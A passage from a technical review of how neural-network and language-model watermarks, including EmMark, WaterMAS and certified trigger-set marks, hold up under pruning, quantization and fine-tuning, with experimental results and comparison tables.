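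Marking took between 1 and 16 seconds for models of up to 13 billion weights, and reading the mark took between 7 seconds and 4 minutes. Marking raised perplexity by no more than 0.001. In theory it shouldn't change the model's answers at all, but 16-bit arithmetic gives slightly different results when the order of addition changes. The top-ranked next token changed about 1% of the time in most cases, and 7.7% of the time in Gemma-7B.

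The weakness is that an attacker can reorder the channels too. When Luan and colleagues randomly reordered as many slots as the code could repair, the owner recovered the message in every one of 2 million trials on each of two models. When they reordered every slot, the owner could never recover the message, although the attack never produced another valid customer's number. The attacker loses almost nothing by reordering every slot, because the model works as before. The owner could no longer identify the customer but would still have evidence of copying, because each channel would still match one in the original.

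All the tests used unstructured pruning. Structured pruning removes channels and leaves gaps in the order, which the decoding procedure would treat as damage. If every slot lost a channel, the standard procedure would fail, although the owner could still look for the customer numbers that fit the surviving order. SpinQuant and similar rotation-based methods would also make decoding harder, because the owner would have to undo the rotation before pairing the channels.

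### Marking the quantized model

An owner can avoid the effects of quantization by quantizing the model before watermarking it. *EmMark* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024) proposes this for companies that install compressed language models on customers' devices. After quantization, each weight is a small integer. EmMark stores a bit by adding 1 to one of these integers or subtracting 1 from it, so each edit is one full quantization step.

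A change of 1 is large when a weight has only about 15 possible values, so EmMark chooses the weights carefully. It gives each one a score,

S = 0.5/|W| + 0.5 × max(A) / (A_i − min(A))

where W is the integer and A_i is the typical activation in the weight's channel, measured in the full-precision model. Lower scores are better. The first part favours large weights, which a change of 1 alters least in proportion. The second favours channels with large activations, where an attacker's changes should do the most harm. EmMark excludes weights that are already at the highest or lowest level.

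Suppose the levels run from −7 to 7 and the activations from 1 to 10:

| Weight | Activation | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.08 | 5.00 | 5.08 |
| 7 | 10 | – | – | Excluded |

The first weight is the best choice. It becomes 7 to store one value of the bit and 5 to store the other. For a 40-bit signature, EmMark shortlists the roughly 2,000 lowest-scoring weights in each layer and uses a secret random seed to pick 40 of them. To read the signature, the owner finds the same positions and subtracts the original integers from the current ones.

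Zhang and Koushanfar tested EmMark on OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion weights and Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion, each quantized to 8 and 4 bits. They recovered every watermark bit from all 18 models, with practically no change in perplexity or accuracy. Placing the watermark at random positions also allowed full recovery but harmed the 4-bit models. For OPT-2.7B, perplexity rose from 14.6 to 27.9 with random positions and stayed at 14.6 with EmMark. That model could hold up to 100 watermark bits in each of its 192 layers before its quality suffered. Inserting the watermark took less than half a second per layer.

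The removal tests are less informative than they look. In one, the attacker randomly chose between 100 and 500 weights in each layer of the 4-bit OPT-2.7B and added 1 to each. More than 99% of the signature survived, but the smallest layers have 6.5 million weights, so even 500 random edits per layer would be expected to hit fewer than one of the model's 7,680 signature bits.

In the other test, the attacker knew the algorithm but not the owner's seed or settings, and tried to overwrite the mark with a new one. After 300 edits per layer, more than 95% of the signature remained, and the model's average accuracy on four language tasks was below 20%. Random guessing should score about 31%, so the low score may reflect a software fault, such as numbers overflowing their 4-bit range, more than a gradual loss of ability. EmMark itself makes 100 edits per layer without harming the model. An attacker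 who chose edits as carefully might make many more than these tests suggest before damaging the model.

### Quantizing a marked model again

Zhang and Koushanfar did not test quantizing a marked model a second time. The result should depend on the new grid. Converting a 4-bit model to 8 bits would preserve nearly everything, because the finer grid has a level close to each of the old ones. Expanding the model to 16 bits and rounding it back to the same 4-bit grid would restore the same integers.

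Going from 8 bits to 4 would do much more damage, because the rounding steps are about 18 times wider and a change of one 8-bit step would usually disappear. In the 8-bit tests, each layer carried 300 bits. If the weights are evenly spread, only about 17 of the 300 marked weights would cross a rounding boundary and still show a change, so the extraction rate, as the paper measures it, would be about 6%.

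The owner could still recognise the model by converting the unmarked original the same way and comparing the two. All 17 weights that differed would have moved in the direction expected from the signature. The chance of this happening by luck is about 1 in 131,000 for a single layer, and a model has many layers. Noise from a method such as GPTQ would weaken this evidence, but the owner could compensate by combining evidence from several layers.

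Switching between 4-bit formats would erase some of the watermark's edits and enlarge others. NF4 spaces its levels widely at the ends of its range, where EmMark tends to put the mark. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 7, and NF4 scales it to 1. Weights of 5 and 6 both round to the NF4 level at 0.72, so an edit from 5 to 6 would vanish, but an edit from 6 to 7 would grow because 7 stays at 1.

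Zhang and Koushanfar also set aside pruning and fine-tuning as threats, arguing that pruning a quantized model destroys the model and that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the quantized weights. The first claim is too strong in general, since Frantar and Alistarh combined 50% pruning and 4-bit weights with little loss. The second no longer holds if someone merges the fine-tuned adapter into the weights and quantizes the result. Magnitude pruning would probably leave most of the watermark intact anyway, because EmMark favours large weights.

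EmMark's main limitation is that it protects only the files that the owner has quantized. If the owner also publishes the 16-bit weights, as developers of open models usually do, anyone can quantize those and get an unmarked copy.

### Tying the mark to weights the model needs

Another approach is to make the model depend on the weights that carry the mark. In 2019, Namba and Sakuma proposed *exponential weighting* for trigger sets. The owner first trains a classifier normally, then rescales the weights in each layer while the classifier learns the triggers:

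w′ = w · exp(T|w|) / max exp(T|w|)

The largest weight in the layer stays the same, and T controls how sharply the smaller ones shrink. With T = 10, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 become 0.5, 0.041 and 0.0006, so the smallest weight's share of the total falls from 6% to 0.1%. The classifier therefore has to learn the triggers mainly through its large weights, which magnitude pruning removes last.

This protects against an attack that trigger sets already tend to survive. It doesn't stop the triggers from relying on neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, which fine-pruning would remove. Namba and Sakuma's triggers may help more, because they are ordinary images with wrong labels and so are likely to activate the same neurons as other ordinary images.

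A 2022 scheme called *fused pruning* uses pruning methods to choose where to put a signature. According to *WaterMAS*, the scheme ranks neurons by three pruning criteria, selects those that all three would preserve, and writes the signature's bits into the signs of their largest weights. Signs of large weights also tend to survive rounding. But an attacker can reverse the signs of a neuron's weights and compensate elsewhere in the network, which changes the bits without affecting the output.

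WaterMAS goes further in making the network depend on its watermark. The owner picks 3,072 weights at random from across the network and sets them to values that encode a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture. The owner then trains the rest of the network, keeping these weights fixed and making the network unusually sensitive to changes in them.

Training often works best if it ends in a flat region, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. WaterMAS looks for a steep region instead, but only in the directions of the marked weights. At each step, the software temporarily moves those weights a short distance in the direction that would lower the loss most:

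w_adv = w − ρ g / ‖g‖

Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to the marked weights, and the distance ρ is 0.01. The software then updates all the other weights to lower the loss at the real position and raise it at the temporary one. If this increases the curvature of the loss from 1 to 100, a disturbance of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 instead of 0.005.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues, who designed WaterMAS, tested it on DeepLabV3, which labels each part of a street scene, and on four image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. They pruned whole neurons, smallest first, at rates from 10% to 90%, and reduced the weights from 16 bits to as few as 2. The owner could recover the mark every time. The table shows the accuracy of the marked classifiers and, for the marked DeepLabV3, the overlap with the correct regions.

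| Compression | VGG16 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV3 | SwinT | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 86.4% | 73.7% | 78.9% | 70.1% |
| 20% pruning | 89.2% | 86.0% | 73.0% | 78.3% | 34.8% |
| 50% pruning | 87.9% | 85.1% | 55.5% | 70.0% | 2.7% |
| 90% pruning | 12.2% | 21.6% | 10.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 bits | 88.2% | 85.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% | 69.9% |
| 4 bits | 16.1% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 10.7% | 26.8% |
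| 2 bits | 10.0% | 10.5% | 13.5% | 10.7% | 2.7% |

No network lost more than half a point at 10% pruning or at 16 bits. All five had failed by 90% pruning or 2 bits, but the watermark was still present.

The length of the mark could explain its recovery after 90% pruning, even without the special training. The owner measures the correlation between the recovered picture and the original. If one marked weight in ten survives, the correlation should be about 0.3, whereas 3,072 unrelated weights would typically give a value within 0.02 of zero.

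At 4 bits, the VGG16 network marked with WaterMAS fell to 16.1% accuracy, while the DeepTracer classifier and the VGG network from the federated-learning study both scored about 80% on the same images. The rounding in the WaterMAS test may have been cruder, or WaterMAS may have made the network too sensitive to tolerate 4-bit weights. In the second case, a legitimate customer would be unable to use ordinary 4-bit compression. Testing unmarked networks with the same rounding would settle the question, but the published comparison includes only marked ones.

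With WaterMAS, each training round also takes between 1.6 and 4.4 times as long as it does without a watermark. Before compression, SwinT lost almost five points of accuracy and VGG16 lost one, while the other three networks changed by less than half a point or improved.

De Sousa Trias and colleagues argue that even an attacker who knows the secret positions can't erase the mark without ruining the network. Their results support this for only some networks. Erasing the 3,072 marked weights reduced performance by 36.6 points for SwinT and 10.2 for MobileNetV3, but only 1.4 for VGG16. An attacker who knows the positions could therefore remove the mark from VGG16 and keep a good classifier.

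### Simulating compression during training

An owner can also compress the model repeatedly while writing the mark. At each training step, software prunes or rounds a temporary copy of the weights, measures how readable the mark is in that copy, and adjusts the full-precision weights to improve it. For a signature like Uchida's, the training loss would become

E = E₀(w) + λ E_R(C(w))

where C is the simulated compression. The ordinary loss still applies to the uncompressed weights, so the model learns its task as usual.

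Rounding complicates this because a tiny change to a weight normally leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and training can't adjust the weight. The usual solution is to round the weight when computing the model's output but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. Simulating several kinds of compression at random should help keep the watermark from depending on one rounding grid or pruning rate, but it also slows training.

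Two recent methods that use related ideas have had only partial success. OpenMark, the text watermark trained to resist weight changes, lost less of its detection rate than distilled KGW after 50% pruning with Wanda, but more after INT8 quantization. The unlearning method by Wang and colleagues, which simulates rounding, reduced but did not prevent the return of forgotten material after 4-bit quantization. Neither result shows how well these ideas would work for a signature or a trigger set, which depend on the weights in different ways.

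### Tests by other researchers

Independent comparisons have not kept up with new designs. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, reviewed more than 190 contributions and found that existing comparisons, including the one by Lukas and colleagues, covered mainly early watermarks.

Researchers who propose a new watermark often compare it with older ones, but rarely put both through the same compression. The 2023 paper on constant-weight codes lists pruning limits for six earlier methods by other groups, from 60% to 95%, next to its own. Most of those numbers come from experiments on other networks, and they don't all measure the same thing. For example, the 65% limit for Uchida's signature is the rate at which every bit was still correct, not the rate at which the signature failed.

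Zhang and Koushanfar tried to mark 18 already quantized models with SpecMark, a rival method designed for full-precision models. It left no readable mark in any of them, because its changes were too small to change the integer weights. The test doesn't show whether a SpecMark mark written at full precision would survive later quantization.

Luan and colleagues timed an earlier method that also stores a message by reordering weights. Reading the order took 7 to 14 minutes, compared with about half a minute to 4 minutes for their own method on the same models. They did not repeat the earlier method's robustness tests because they considered its weakness to deliberate reordering already known.

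The *WaterMAS* experiments, which included four earlier white-box marks, provide the most useful outside evidence. One of the marks, HufuNet, hides part of a small second network inside the model. It lowered the accuracy of three classifiers by 4 to 7 points, although De Sousa Trias and colleagues suggest that better settings might have helped. An attacker who knew the key could remove HufuNet, fused pruning or Uchida's signature with almost no loss of accuracy. The fourth mark, which, like WaterMAS, makes the network sensitive to its marked weights, was much harder to remove, and removing it lowered accuracy by 5 to 45 points. These tests all concern deliberate removal with the key, and the paper reports compression results only for WaterMAS.

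## Does an accurate compressed model always keep its mark?

An accurate compressed model usually keeps its mark, but nothing guarantees it. The case for expecting a guarantee goes like this:

1. People choose compression methods that keep a model's outputs close to the original's.
2. The mark is part of what these methods keep close.
3. A compressed model that is still useful therefore still carries its mark.

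Gloaguen and colleagues used a short version of this argument to explain why text watermarks survived their tests. But the argument doesn't hold for every accurate copy, as Jiang, Fang and Gong (2023) showed in *IPCert* using a CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 triggers. They gave an attacker the triggers and searched for a small change to the weights that would erase the planted labels without harming ordinary accuracy. They measured distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Moving the weights a distance of 2 was enough to bring trigger accuracy almost to zero while preserving ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning moved them about 16, yet 61% of the triggers still worked.

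The direction of a change can therefore matter more than its size. Compression software doesn't use the triggers or search for a harmful direction, so the argument might still hold in practice.

### Calibration data without the secret inputs

Methods such as GPTQ keep outputs close to the original model's on their calibration data, which contain no secret prompts. Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.34 and 0.24, and the rounding step is 0.1. The two inputs are equal in all the calibration data, but the secret prompt makes them opposite.

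| | Original | Simple rounding | Rounding with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.34, 0.24 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Output for ordinary input (1, 1) | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Output for secret input (1, −1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Compensation raises the second weight to make up for rounding the first one down. This reduces the error on ordinary inputs from 0.08 to 0.02 but removes the response to the secret input.

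Many marks, however, don't depend on such unusual directions. A text watermark affects ordinary text, and DeepTracer's triggers use the same neurons as ordinary images. A planted answer can also tolerate some error if its score is far enough above the others. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves a condition of this kind under which guarantees for a pruned classifier also hold for the original. Applied to a trigger, the condition means that if compression changes no class score by more than τ, a planted label that leads by more than 2τ still wins, because its own score can fall by at most τ and any other score can rise by at most τ. For example, a label that leads by 5 still wins if every score changes by less than 2.5.

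The bound has to hold for the trigger itself, and closeness on calibration data doesn't establish that. The owner has the triggers, so they can measure the change directly. They could also compress the model twice, once with ordinary calibration data and once with the triggers added. If the replies survived only the second time, the choice of calibration data would have caused the loss. Calibration data can't explain every loss, because FPEdit kept only 15% of its replies on Qwen3-8B after NF4 quantization, which uses no calibration data.

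### Signatures and unchanged outputs

A model can lose its watermark while its outputs stay the same. Lukas and colleagues tested DeepSigns, which stores the watermark's bits in the activations of a hidden layer. Randomly reordering the neurons removed the watermark on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without changing the outputs.

On CIFAR-10, their attack on Uchida's signature subtracts 1.5 times the average filter from every filter in a layer. The new average is −0.5 times the old one, so every sum behind the signature changes sign. The attack also adds some random noise before ten rounds of retraining.

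A compressed model can also lose accuracy but keep its mark. *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) puts two marks in one classifier, a trigger set from the clients who train it and another mark from the server. Beyond 60% pruning, the clients' mark and the classifier's accuracy both collapsed, but the server's mark was unaffected. After INT8 quantization, the server's mark was stable and 92.4% of the clients' mark remained, while accuracy fell to 63.9%.

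Rounding and unstructured pruning keep a model's weights, as well as its outputs, close to the original's, which is a good reason to expect a signature in the weights to survive. This reasoning doesn't extend to structured pruning or rotation. Realigning the weights with the original's would show whether one of these methods had destroyed the signature or only moved it.

### Training after pruning

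Recovery training can weaken a mark while it improves the model. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, 500 steps of training on web text cut detection of the distilled KGW watermark to 35% and improved the perplexity of the model's text from 6.6 to 5.7.

How well the watermark survives further training depends heavily on the training data and method. After 500 steps on mathematics problems, detection on general text was still 75%, and with low-rank adapters it was 99%. Using more tokens to distill the watermark into the model also helped. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this in a small GPT-2 model. After 500 steps on web text, detection at a 1% false-positive rate was 74% when the watermark had been distilled with 40 million tokens and 90% with 9 billion.

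These models had not been pruned, so the results don't show how pruning and training combine. Recovery training might reinforce a text watermark if the pruned model learns to imitate the marked original, since the owner planted the watermark through similar training. A useful experiment would compare three copies of one marked model: one pruned, one trained further, and one pruned and then trained on the same data.

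### Certified watermarks

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a mark will survive any change to the model up to a stated size, whatever method is used. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) presented the first such guarantee. It applies to a trigger set, but the owner needs the suspect model's weights to check it.

The owner makes many copies of the suspect model and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight in each copy. They then measure each copy's trigger accuracy and take the median. This is *randomized smoothing*. If someone moves the original weights a short distance, the noisy copies of the new model largely overlap with those of the old one, so the median can't fall far. For any change δ of a distance less than ε, the guarantee is

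median trigger accuracy at θ + δ ≥ the Φ(−ε/σ) quantile of trigger accuracy at θ

where θ stands for the original weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When σ and ε are both 1, Φ(−1) is about 16%. So if 84% of the original's noisy copies have a trigger accuracy of at least 51%, no model within a distance of 1 can have a median below 51%.

To make the triggers survive the noise, Bansal and colleagues also added noise to the weights during training. The table gives the guaranteed trigger accuracy for a content mark in a ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights. The last row shows how much an attacker trying to ruin a CIFAR-10 classifier could lower its ordinary accuracy within the same distance.

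| Distance | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 1 | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 74% |
| Worst-case accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 80.5% | 76.2% | 67.1% | 56.1% |

More noise gives a stronger guarantee but a worse classifier. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy was 89.3% without the noise, 86.0% at σ = 1 and 84.2% at σ = 1.2. At σ = 1.5, training failed with the same settings.

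### Do the certificates cover quantization?

Rounding to 4 bits usually moves the weights much further than these certificates allow. With n weights and a step of Δ, the typical total distance is Δ√(n/12). For 10 million weights and a step of 0.01, this is

0.01 × √(10,000,000 / 12) ≈ 9.1

Rounding to 4 bits gives a step of about 0.01 if the weights run from −0.08 to 0.08. At 8 bits, the same weights would move only about 0.6 in total, which is within the certified distance for CIFAR-10. If they ran from −0.4 to 0.4, 8-bit rounding would move them 2.9 and the certificate would not apply. Pruning would exceed the certified distance by even more. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, deleting the half closest to zero moves them about 17.

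More computation wouldn't solve the problem. At σ = 1, a guarantee for a distance of 9 would depend on the worst 1 in 10^19 noisy copies, but Bansal and colleagues used only 10,000.

A mark can survive changes larger than the certified distance. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of 10 million weights moves a copy a distance of about 3,200, and the triggers still worked in most of these copies. If rounding errors behave like random noise, rounding that moves the weights by another 9 should make almost no difference to this result. The certified distance is much smaller than 3,200 because it also covers changes designed to remove the mark.

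A change of 1.8 in the most harmful direction can reduce a CIFAR-10 classifier to 8.4% accuracy, so Bansal and colleagues consider a certificate beyond that distance meaningless. But other directions can do much less harm, and the classifier that Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned was still 92% accurate at a distance of about 16. A guarantee at 9 that covered only the changes rounding makes would be valuable to an owner.

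Recovery training would also quickly move the weights outside the certified region. Even at a low learning rate, one round of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 moved the weights by 2.85. After 50 rounds, the noise-based check still gave 100% trigger accuracy, but ordinary queries gave only 9.4%, about chance level, so an owner who could only query the model would not have detected the watermark.

### Later guarantees

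Jiang and colleagues improved the certificate by taking a majority vote among the noisy copies for each trigger separately. If at least a share p_A of the copies give the planted label and at most p_B give any other label, the vote can't change within a distance of

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

With σ = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, r is 1.28. On CIFAR-10, all 100 triggers were safe up to 1.25. None of 50 independently trained models matched more than 15% of the labels, so the noise did not make false matches common. But even if all 10,000 noisy copies agreed on a label, the certified r would be only about 3.1, far short of 9.

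A limit on the change to each weight would suit quantization better than a limit on the total distance. Simple rounding with a step of 0.01 never moves a weight by more than 0.005, however many weights there are. *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) extended certificates to this kind of limit, with a certified size that doesn't shrink as the model grows. Such a certificate for changes of 0.005 would fully cover simple rounding at that step. It would not automatically cover GPTQ, which can move a weight by more than half a step, or pruning, which moves each deleted weight all the way to zero.

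*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes a mark stored outside the classifier's weights. A separate program gives the planted label when a trigger comes with a valid cryptographic code, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Changing the weights cannot affect this mark, so it survives any compression that leaves the program in place. However, the scheme assumes that outsiders can only query the model. Anyone who has the files can delete the program, and a converter that copies only the weights would leave it behind.

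### Which fails first?

The table compares the removal and utility thresholds in the main studies. A classifier counts as failed once it loses more than five points of accuracy, unless the study used its own limit. "Above" means the mark or model had not failed at the highest pruning rate tested, and "below" means it had not failed at the lowest number of bits tested.

| Mark and test | Compression | Mark fails | Model fails | First to fail |
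|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message designed to vanish in INT8 | INT8 | 8 bits | Below 8 bits | Mark, by design |
| Constant-weight code, ResNet50 | Magnitude pruning, then retraining | Most messages lost at 92% | Probably above 92% | Probably the mark |
| Instructional Fingerprinting, tested by Xu and colleagues | Structured pruning (Taylor) | By 20% | Disputed at 20% | Depends on the perplexity limit |
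| FPEdit, Qwen3-8B | NF4 | 15% of replies left at 4 bits | Not measured | Unknown, possibly the mark |
| NeuralMark without averaging, Yao and colleagues | Random deletion, one layer | 40–60% | 40–60% | Unclear |
| Embedding mark, Guo and colleagues | Zeroing neurons | Weakens beyond 30% | Weakens beyond 30% | Unclear |
| Clients' trigger set, *Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* | Pruning | Beyond 60% | Beyond 60% | Both together |
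| Uchida's signature, 2017 | Magnitude pruning, one layer | Above 80% | Not measured | Unknown |
| LineageMark, OPT-1.3B | Random deletion | Above 60% | Not measured | Unknown |
| Message in channel order | GPTQ; SparseGPT and Wanda | Below 2 bits; above 70% | Not measured | Unknown, probably the model |
| Distilled KGW and GaussMark, Gloaguen and colleagues | Quantization; unstructured pruning | Below 4 bits; above 50% | Just past the same limits | Probably the model |
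| NeuralMark with averaging, Yao and colleagues | Random deletion, one layer | Above 80% | By 40% | Model |
| DeepTracer on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues | Magnitude pruning | 90% | Before 90% | Model |
| DeepTracer on CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues | Quantization | 2 bits | 3 bits | Model |
| Federated trigger set, VGG on CIFAR-10, even split | Quantization | 2 bits | 3 bits | Model |
| *WaterMAS*, VGG16 | Pruning neurons; quantization | Above 90%; below 2 bits | 50–90%; 4 bits | Model |
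| SELF, Llama-2-7B | SliceGPT | Above 25% | By 25% | Model |
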